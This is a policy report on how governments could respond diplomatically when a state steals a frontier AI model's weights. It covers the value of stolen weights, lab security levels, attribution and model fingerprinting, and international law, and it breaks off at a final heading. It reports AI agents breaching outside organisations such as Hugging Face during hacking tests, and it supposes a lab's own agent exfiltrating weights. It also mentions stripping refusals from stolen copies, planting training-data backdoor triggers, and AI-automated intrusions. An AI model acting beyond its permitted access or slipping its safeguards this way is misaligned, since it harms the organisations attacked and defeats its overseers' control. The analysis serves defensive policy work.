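# How governments could respond diplomatically when a state steals an AI model's weights

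## What does a state gain by stealing an AI model, and has it happened?

A state steals an AI model when its intelligence service secretly copies the files that make another country's AI system work. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them, and Chinese developers are some months behind. As of early December 2026, no government or company had publicly confirmed such a theft. American legislators, former officials and security researchers still regard it as a serious possibility. A government that discovered one would have to decide how to deal with the state responsible, and that decision would depend heavily on what that state had gained.

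### What a copy is worth

A large AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, and each use costs very little. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are now old, but the gap explains the appeal of theft, since a thief pays only to run a model that the victim paid to train.

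According to RAND, someone who holds a model's weights also needs chips for inference and the model's architecture to run the model. The architecture is the structure that exists before training begins. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy in someone else's data centre. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it to remove its built-in refusals.

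The most immediate use of a stolen model is hacking. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises the US Congress that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. He thought they were growing because the best models had begun to offer a tactical advantage, especially in finding software flaws. His example was Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Outsiders could not test it, so a rival government would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

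Other uses take longer to produce benefits. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, described models that companies keep for internal use, some of which help write code and conduct AI research. A state with such a model could use it to help develop its successor, or use its outputs to train smaller models that need fewer chips. The article also expected military use, citing the Chinese military's existing use of American models whose weights are public.

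A state might also steal a model that can break encryption in order to read material it has already collected. In December 2026, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards, according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. The US National Security Agency warned at the same time that adversaries were already storing encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. The agency and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

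### What the thief still lacks

A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips for every copy it runs, so the capacity of its own data centres limits how many hacking operations or research tasks the model can handle at once. China faces this limit. Lohn noted that Beijing has promoted domestic chips even when that means near-term shortages. A Chinese agency could probably put a stolen model to work on a few important targets quickly, but wide use across the economy would compete with every other demand for the same chips.

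A state that steals only a model's weights also doesn't get the staff's knowledge, so it has one model while the victim goes on to train the next. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen research methods. Stolen weights can be run and adapted immediately. A new training method provides no immediate capability, but a state with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to one model after another. The two overlap, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

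A stolen model loses its value sooner if the country that stole it is close behind in AI development. Lohn estimated that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year, and Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, put the gap at seven to eight months. If those estimates hold, a stolen copy gives China roughly what its own companies would have built six to eight months later anyway. Those months can still matter, because intruders who use the model to enter foreign networks may keep their access long after the model is out of date, and a model that speeds up research could permanently shorten the gap.

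Lohn also gave reasons why China might not want American models very much. Chinese companies compete mainly by reaching many users with cheap models that anyone can download, and the government blocks American AI services. Beijing also has reason to fear hidden instructions, because US researchers found that 250 documents planted in a model's training data were enough to insert a trigger that changes its behaviour. These reasons make a theft for a narrow purpose, such as hacking or finding out what the other side can do, easier to imagine than one meant to supply Chinese industry.

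### Why the loss is permanent

The victim of a weight theft still has its model but has permanently lost exclusive possession of it. A copy of a file is identical to the original, and whoever has one copy can make more in hours. If the stealing state returned a disk or erased one in front of inspectors, that would do little to prove that it had no other copies.

RAND described at least one leading model, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about language models from Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta's model spread online, where no company could withdraw it. RAND named no state in connection with either leak. Unlike an anonymous leaker, an intelligence service would probably keep a valuable copy to itself, so the weights may stay in only a few places under one government's control for some time. The victim state cannot negotiate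 their return, but it can try to influence how the other government uses them, whether it passes them on, and whether it steals again.

### What is not weight theft

American politicians use "stealing AI" for several different things, and the remedies differ.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the outputs, which a customer account provides, but not to the weights. Infosecurity Magazine described a case that Anthropic made public in February 2026, in which three Chinese laboratories sent millions of queries to its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* recounted accusations from the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic that also concern distillation. The "theft" in the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a Senate bill of April 2026, is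 distillation too. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether existing US law prohibits distillation. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That conclusion concerns copying through outputs and gives no evidence that anyone took weights.

The theft of research secrets has a clearer record in court. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage, according to the news site PixelMind AI. Three years earlier an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of the design of its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief. A person can memorize some secrets of this sort, but weights run to terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing when someone copies them out.

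Lohn estimated that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled AI chips. This smuggling matters for weight theft because the chips a thief has determine how much it can use a stolen model.

Nobody needs to steal weights that a developer has published. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so for now theft mostly threatens American companies that keep theirs closed. That could change if a Chinese laboratory took the lead and stopped publishing. American agencies also spy on a large scale. RAND cited a press report that they carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

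### How well the laboratories protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that companies and officials now commonly use. A system at each level can probably withstand a particular class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions with the resources that RAND assigns to each class.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough scale of the operation |
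|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
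| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimated that the most capable states can mount SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, so a laboratory at SL3 is exposed to the routine work of a large intelligence service. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) later offered a first set of requirements for it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

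On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The Reuters account, which Daily Sabah carried, attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said Reuters could not verify it. Gupta reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither company was fully at SL3. She said stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting staff access, which would slow the companies' work.

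Anthropic replied that the assessments came from RAND, which had no access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). It also said that it limits what it publishes about its defences to avoid helping attackers. RAND did not answer Reuters' questions. Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to the rating's precision, since an outsider may miss controls that a company keeps secret. It weakens the main conclusion less, because Anthropic had acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. The company believed that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection.

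Others in Washington share this view. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP reported his testimony in *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*.

### The public record

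Weak defences show that a theft is possible, but there is much less evidence that one has happened. In autumn 2026, Alper reported for Reuters that only a few cases of malicious actors stealing weights were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

Google's findings over the year suggest growing interest in stealing AI models. In February 2026 Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced state-linked hacking groups, although attempts at distillation were frequent. By September its threat analysts were reporting that state-sponsored spies and criminal gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter, citing a Chinese campaign as an example, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The details made public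 so far concern research data. A China-linked group spent more than two years seeking information on AI, among other subjects, from American and Canadian research institutions, according to CP24's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026). Beijing denies such allegations and says it opposes hacking, The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reported.

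Members of Congress have asked AI companies for more information. In April 2026 senators wrote to nine companies, asking among other things whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that the letters also asked how many Chinese nationals had access to weights and set a deadline of 20 May. On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. He argued that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. The companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, and no public answer from any of them is known as of early December 2026.

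This silence is weak evidence either way. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. A company may not know that its weights have been stolen, and a government that knows may have reasons to say nothing.

A government that learns of such a theft has three main diplomatic responses. It can publicly name the other state and demand that it answer for the act. It can raise the matter in private talks, where neither side has to defend a position before an audience. It can also seek a monitoring agreement that would limit what the other state may do with the copy and provide ways to check compliance. A government can combine these responses. Private talks may come before or after a public accusation, and either could lead to negotiations on limits.

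## What can the victim prove, and what can it afford to reveal?

The victim state has to work out what it knows before it chooses a response. An accusation that another state stole a model combines four claims: that the weights left the laboratory, that a particular group of hackers took them, that a government directed the group, and that someone is now running the copy. The victim may be certain of one claim and have almost no evidence for another, and the accused state can focus its denial on the claim with the least evidence.

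### Four claims and their evidence

Evidence that weights left the laboratory comes mainly from the laboratory's own records. Its logs may show who opened the files and how much data went out. But evidence of a break-in doesn't prove that anything was copied. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that hackers entered several US agencies' systems in 2026, and that investigators had not yet established whether the hackers had obtained particularly sensitive information. A government may also learn from an intercept or an agent that a foreign service has the files. The laboratory might then have no trace of the theft to confirm the intelligence.

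To identify the group, investigators compare the intruders' tools, servers and habits with those in earlier cases. Private companies do much of this work, and victims often depend on it. Microsoft gives the provisional label "Storm" to groups it is still trying to identify, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft confirms China link to SharePoint hacks*. When hackers broke into the IT services company ConnectWise in October 2026, its chief executive relied partly on Microsoft's analysis in blaming a Chinese state-aligned group, according to *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026).

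A victim can correctly identify a group that broke into its network and still blame the wrong one for the theft. Microsoft's *One intrusion, two cyberattackers* (2026) described how investigators pursuing one group in a network discovered a second, unrelated one. If two groups had been inside a laboratory's network, proof that one of them was there would not show which had copied the weights.

Government direction is harder to prove, partly because states use contractors. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, gave an example in an opinion article (Lee (2026), in *Dark models*). In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a hacking group that the FBI calls QTFY. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. A client list is good evidence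 of a relationship, but it doesn't show that a client ordered a particular break-in. Proving that would take an intercepted order, a payment record or a witness, which are among the things an intelligence service least wants to reveal.

Evidence that a stolen model is in use may be the hardest to get. Lee also described an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the operation in detail but could not determine which model had run it. A victim hacked with a stolen American model could have the same difficulty identifying it.

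### How long attribution takes

Companies have sometimes named the responsible group within days, while other public accusations came months or years after the intrusion. The dates below come from Computer Weekly and Lee, from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*, and from BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025).

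| Intrusion | First sign or known activity | Public accusation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise | Suspicious activity, 15 October 2026 | Microsoft names a China-aligned group, 21 October | 6 days |
| Microsoft SharePoint servers | Attempted break-ins, about 7 July 2025 | Microsoft names Chinese groups, 22 July | About 2 weeks |
| Hacking campaign run with Anthropic's Claude | Anthropic notices misuse, mid-September 2025 | Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, November | About 2 months |
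| QTFY's entry into US energy laboratories and health institutes | Intrusions, September 2024 | Justice Department seizes domains, August 2026 | Almost 2 years |

These intervals measure when someone spoke publicly, which may be long after investigators reached a conclusion. Anthropic's investigation took ten days. Governments also tend to make accusations later than companies do. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for break-ins at its Exchange email servers on 2 March 2021, and the United States and its allies blamed hackers tied to the Ministry of State Security on 19 July, four and a half months later. If a stolen model gives China a six-to-eight-month advantage, an accusation after that long a delay would come when more than half of the advantage had gone.

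States have not agreed on a standard of proof for such accusations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should substantiate claims that another state had organised wrongful acts, but did not specify how much evidence that requires. American intelligence agencies attach low, moderate or high confidence to their judgements, which describes the quality of the evidence rather than certainty. Companies have adopted these terms too. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese government backed the 2025 hacking campaign. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* reported that the company cited the hackers' digital infrastructure and other clues.

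The Chinese embassy called Anthropic's conclusion "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with AI risk, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attackers. His question was reasonable, because Anthropic had not specified the clues it relied on and outsiders could not check its conclusion without them.

### Comparing a suspected copy with the original

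If the victim can access a suspected copy, it can use model fingerprinting to test whether the copy derives from its own model. The most reliable tests compare the two models' weights.

Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights retain traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models had separate starting points. Many of a model's internal units can be reordered without changing its answers, so the researchers shuffle one model's units to create versions that training could equally well have produced. They check whether the second model matches the original more closely than the shuffled versions. If they make 999 shuffled versions and the original is a closer match than all of them, the probability of that result for independent models is about one in 1,000. A faster variant can establish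 much smaller probabilities.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. Because a thief could defeat this test by rearranging the weights, the researchers built a second one that works despite rearrangement and changes of architecture. It separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers had retrained whole layers, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

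Comparing weights can also distinguish theft from distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random weights, so it tests as independent however closely its answers resemble the original's. A match would undercut a claim that a Chinese company had only copied an American model's outputs. It would not show who took the weights or when, and the victim would have to rule out a shared ancestor, such as a published model that both developers had adapted.

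Tests that use only a model's outputs are much weaker. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions, introduced small spelling errors and compared how the answers changed. They applied the method to 13 original models and 149 possible descendants. With the threshold set so that no more than 1 per cent of unrelated models triggered a false alarm, the test caught 40 per cent of the real descendants, the best result among comparable methods. A method with access to the models' internals caught 63 per cent.

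A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is a serious problem when a government may use the result to accuse another state. Suppose the government tests 101 models, one of which derives from the stolen weights. It should expect about one false match and has only a 40 per cent chance of identifying the derived model, so a match is more likely to be wrong than right.

Similar training data can also make unrelated models look related. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models' internal states favoured in response to 250 fixed questions. Models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, while models adapted from the same original scored 0.39. Correcting for shared vocabulary nearly closed the gap, but the independently trained models still scored higher. A developer could fairly cite such results in its defence if the only evidence against it were a resemblance.

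A laboratory can make a theft easier to prove by planting a fingerprint in its model beforehand, usually by training the model to give distinctive answers to certain questions. Some fingerprints survive further training better than others. *KinGuard* (2026) found that light further training completely erased one earlier type, while its own survived better. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a different fingerprint remained almost intact after similar training. *EverTracer* (2025) also reported good results, but acknowledged that it had used a light form of retraining and had not compared it with retraining the whole model. An intelligence service with plenty of chips could retrain a stolen model much more heavily than these experiments did.

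All of these methods require access that the victim of state espionage probably won't have. Comparing weights requires the suspect's files, and Han and colleagues' output test requires 200 answers from each model to questions the tester chooses. If the copy runs only inside a closed military or intelligence facility, the victim can get neither unless it has a spy there or the other government admits inspectors. Fingerprinting is more useful if the stealing state passes the weights to a company that offers the model to the public. Even then, a neutral expert repeating the stronger test would need access to the original weights, which the victim is trying to protect.

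### Proof that destroys its source

The best evidence of a stolen copy in a closed facility would probably come from espionage. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued that states often want to reveal intelligence about another state's violations but hold back because disclosure would expose sources and methods (the agents, intercepts and techniques that produced the intelligence). If Washington announced that a stolen model was running at a named facility on a particular date, Chinese investigators could list the people and systems that might have revealed this.

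Losing an intelligence source would be especially damaging after a weight theft, because the victim will want to know for months or years how the other state uses the copy and whether anyone else receives it. If the victim exposes a source to persuade other governments, it may lose the only one that could answer those questions.

Carnegie and Carson studied nuclear proliferation, where an international inspectorate offered a partial solution. Governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it improved its ability to protect secret information, and the agency could assess the evidence without publishing it. This also gave influence to the states with the most intelligence, and an accused government would have reason to resent that. As of early December 2026, no international body played a similar role for AI.

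The case of Klaus Fuchs shows how a government can work around the problem. From 1943 American codebreakers studied Soviet cables in a project later known as Venona. The Soviet cipher was unbreakable if key material was never reused, but its makers had duplicated some pages. By 1949 decrypted messages pointed to a scientist who had passed atomic bomb secrets to Moscow during the war. Investigators concluded that he was Fuchs, a German-born physicist by then working at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

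British officials could not present the decrypts in court without exposing the codebreaking. The security service, MI5, watched Fuchs for months and found nothing it could use. Its interrogator, William Skardon, then questioned him without revealing the source of the suspicion. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, which gave prosecutors evidence they could use in place of the decrypts. On 1 March a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The Soviet government still denied any connection with him.

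The same intelligence was not enough to prosecute a suspect who did not confess. The decrypts also identified Theodore Hall, a young American physicist who had worked on the bomb. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the United States never charged him. By then Moscow had learned of the codebreaking from its own agents, including William Weisband, who worked among the codebreakers. Washington still kept the decrypts from the public until 1995, partly because officials doubted a court would accept them. Officials deciding whether to reveal a source should therefore ask how much the other side already knows.

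A victim state today could likewise look for a second body of evidence that it can safely make public. If an employee copied the weights, a prosecution might supply that evidence. If hackers took them from abroad, the suspects will stay in their own country, and the best substitute may be a technical report by a security company that found the same group independently. The laboratory may also be unwilling to publish its logs.

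A government can also announce its conclusion and withhold the evidence, but other states have reason to be wary of that. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented intercepts and satellite images to the UN Security Council as proof of Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Showing the evidence privately to allies or to the accused government exposes less of it than publishing it would. Whether a government should speak or stay silent depends partly on whom it needs to convince.

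### When AI tools carry out the break-in

Many current attribution methods depend on the habits of human hackers, and AI tools are taking over some of the work that reveals those habits. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials considered China-linked hackers "most likely responsible" for recent break-ins at US agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. The targets included an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Department of Agriculture. The intruders used Artex, a tool that connects to a language model and automates much of an attack.

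Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026) reports that the first clues to Chinese involvement in the CIA case included the use of Artex and other forensic details, and that officials later became more confident. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation as politically motivated and called for international cooperation on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. Gulf News noted that a November FBI alert about Artex had not publicly connected the tool to these break-ins or attributed them to China.

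The use of Artex is poor evidence of a state's involvement, because anyone could download the tool. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. He withdrew it in October, but modified copies continued to spread, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

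Criminals use Artex too. The security company CrowdStrike thought that a 26-year-old in China had used it to steal data from South Korean banks. It had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, based on the tool's origin and Chinese-language prompts (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). Those clues would fit a state employee just as well, and an intruder from another country could imitate them. The choice of AI model adds little evidence of who the attacker is, because the FBI found that Artex attackers in general most often used Chinese models.

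Researchers can track Artex fairly easily because of the way its author wrote the code, according to Infobae, and the FBI described its traffic as noisy. Investigators can also examine the servers an intruder rented, the targets it chose and what it did with the stolen data. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the Artex activity it had recorded came from different China-linked groups, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Automation may therefore leave a government reasonably sure which country an attack came from but less sure which group was responsible or who ordered it. It does little to hinder a government in establishing whether weights left the laboratory, since the transfer would appear in the logs whether a person or a program started it.

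When hackers run a model themselves, investigators lose one source of evidence, the developer's view of their accounts. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because it could see the accounts the attackers were using. Lee argued that attacks with Chinese models are harder to trace because Chinese AI companies do not report such incidents. Attacks with a stolen American model would be at least as hard to trace.

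### When a laboratory's own agents are suspects

An accused state could also blame the laboratory's own AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. This explanation has become more plausible in 2026. In July, four days after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests that dated back to April.

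A government accused of stealing weights could suggest that an AI agent inside the laboratory had sent out the files on its own. It could add that the laboratory would rather blame foreign spies than admit its own negligence. The second claim is somewhat plausible, because a company facing lawsuits and regulation would have a motive to blame someone else.

The laboratory can test the suggestion, since its agents run on computers that it controls or rents. Investigators can compare the time and route of the transfer with records of what each agent was doing. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack traced more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, which shows how detailed such records can be. A review by outside experts would be more convincing abroad than the laboratory's own assurance. If the logs are incomplete, or if the laboratory refuses to show them to anyone, the suggestion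 will be much harder to dismiss.

Evidence that a foreign service planned the operation would largely rule out this explanation, but evidence that the service has the weights would not, because an agent could have placed the files on a poorly protected server where foreign spies later found them. In that case, the victim state would be wrong to accuse the other government of breaking into the laboratory, even though that government had the model.

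## Does stealing a model break any treaty or rule of international law?

A government that can prove another state stole a model may accuse that state of breaking an existing commitment, or use the exposed theft to demand a new one. As of early December 2026, a government making the accusation would struggle to find a rule that both the United States and China accept and that clearly covers an intelligence service copying a company's files.

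### Spying and sovereignty

No treaty bans spying in peacetime. Lawyers usually start from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study in which an international group of experts set out how they thought existing law applied to cyber operations. It is not binding, but governments often refer to it. Under its Rule 32, cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, part of an online legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. A spy who disabled a hospital's computers while searching them could therefore break international law, and most of the experts thought that the purpose of spying would not excuse the damage.

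Copying weights from abroad does not damage the laboratory's computers or the original files. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that a remote operation violated sovereignty only if it caused harm, according to the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. Losing exclusive possession of a frontier model is a serious injury, but hard to fit into a test designed mainly for broken equipment and disrupted government services.

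The United States has taken a similar position. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory. A year later the US government said that remote cyber operations can sometimes be unlawful but are not banned outright, especially when their effects are minimal. If the United States accused China of violating its sovereignty by copying files, it would have to explain why its own agencies may do the same.

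The British legal scholar Russell Buchan disagrees. His *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (2016) argues that intrusion alone is a violation. He relies partly on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending warships into its waters to collect evidence of mines. In his reading, the unauthorised entry was enough for the court, whatever the ships did there. He applies the same reasoning to servers because they also stand on some state's territory, so entering one without permission is unlawful whether a government or a company owns it. If a laboratory kept its weights in a data centre abroad, however, the intrusion would violate the host country's sovereignty.

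The two sides also disagree about how states behave. Buchan wrote that states that discover they have been spied on treat it as a violation of their territory. Ney pointed to the many governments that had said nothing about publicly known intrusions, and concluded that states had not agreed on a ban. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because governments protest against spying and also do it.

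Support for the stricter view has grown. France regards any unauthorised penetration of its systems by a state as a breach of sovereignty, and Iran has said something similar. The African Union joined them in January 2024. Terry (2024) argued in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that the African Union's statement made it very difficult to maintain that harmless spying is lawful. China would find it awkward to defend entering foreign servers because it has long championed sovereignty in cyberspace. The United States would also be in an awkward position if it adopted the French view only after becoming the victim.

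The victim state has a stronger case if someone took the weights from inside its territory. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09* considers a hypothetical case in which a foreign military unit steals hundreds of terabytes of companies' data, with help from a diplomat and a company employee. The diplomat may have violated the victim state's sovereignty by spying while on its territory, and so may the employee if the foreign state was directing him. The analysis does not hold the foreign state responsible on this ground for the military unit, which operated from its own country. A state that paid a laboratory employee to carry the weights out would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that took the same files over the internet.

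International law also prohibits intervention in another state's affairs, but only when the intervention is coercive. Chatham House (2019), a British research institute, describes coercion as behaviour that deprives a state of free will to compel an outcome. Secretly copying a model does not force the victim state to do anything. Threatening to use the copy unless the victim changed its policy might qualify as coercion, but the breach would then be the threat rather than the copying.

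### What the existing texts cover

Four international texts might seem to prohibit the theft more specifically.

| Text | Legal force | United States and China | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS agreement, Article 39 | Binding treaty | Both are parties | Concerns the legal protection a state provides for trade secrets |
| UN norms of responsible state behaviour, 2015 | Voluntary | Both have endorsed them | Do not mention theft of business secrets |
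| G20 statement, 2015 | Political pledge | Both joined it | Covers only theft meant to help companies |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Treaty not yet in force | China has signed; the United States has not | Requires states to make hacking a crime, but does not ban state espionage |

TRIPS is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Article 39 requires members to give people and companies a way to stop others from acquiring or using their secret information by dishonest commercial practices. The information must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The weights of a closed model would probably qualify. An accused state could cite the laboratories' low security ratings, but steps can be reasonable without being strong enough to stop a major intelligence service.

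Article 39 of TRIPS obliges China to provide legal protection for trade secrets, so Washington might have a complaint if Chinese courts refused to act against a Chinese company selling a stolen model. But the article does not expressly forbid a government's own spies from stealing secrets abroad. States have not agreed that TRIPS covers this, according to CCDCOE, and Malawer (2015), in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, acknowledged that a remedy would require a creative reading of the agreement. It is also unclear whether the laboratory could sue the foreign state itself, in a national court or under an investment treaty.

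TRIPS also has a security exception, Article 73. A member may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, which would give China grounds for refusing to discuss an intelligence facility. It may also take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. Governments cannot decide entirely for themselves when the exception applies. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted Saudi Arabia's use of it for some measures against Qatar, but rejected it for the failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. Even a favourable ruling might achieve little. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked appointments to it, so a losing government could keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing.

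The UN norms come from a 2015 report by government experts. Under them, states should not damage critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. Copying weights damages nothing, and the norm on territory applies only if the operation was unlawful for some other reason. CCDCOE notes that the report does not mention economic cyber espionage. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and agreed in 2025 to create a permanent forum for discussing them, but the norms remain voluntary.

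The G20's November 2015 communiqué says that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" (ICT is information and communications technology). The pledge expressly covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. China had accepted a similar pledge two months earlier in a bilateral agreement with the United States. President Obama said that the United States had drafted the G20's cyber norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*.

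The G20 pledge applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". *Cyber Sections of the Latest G20 Leaders' Communiqué* (Poplin, 2015) reads it as aimed at commercial spying, particularly by China, while leaving room for national security intelligence. The pledge has no inspectors, court or penalties to enforce it. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, a later briefing note for G20 leaders, concluded that the threat was more significant than ever. A victim state could still quote the pledge to embarrass a government that had accepted it, provided the victim could show that the theft was meant to help companies.

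The UN Convention against Cybercrime, the newest of the texts, requires states to pass and apply a criminal law against hacking, but it contains no separate promise by governments to refrain from spying. Article 7 requires each party to make it a crime to enter a computer system "without right", according to the text that the Council of the European Union published as *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). An intruder who copied weights would commit that offence, but a hacker working for an intelligence service would probably have authority under that country's own law. The convention's rules on sharing electronic evidence might help against a criminal gang, but they would be much less useful if the victim had to request the evidence from the government that ordered the theft.

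The convention is also far from taking effect, which requires 40 ratifications. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union have signed, but the United States has not. The State Department told The Record after the signing ceremony in October 2025 that it was still reviewing the treaty, which is open for signature until 31 December 2026. The three states that have ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have all opted out of its provision for taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. If China did the same on ratifying, the victim could not use the convention to take it to the court.

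### Spying for security and spying for companies

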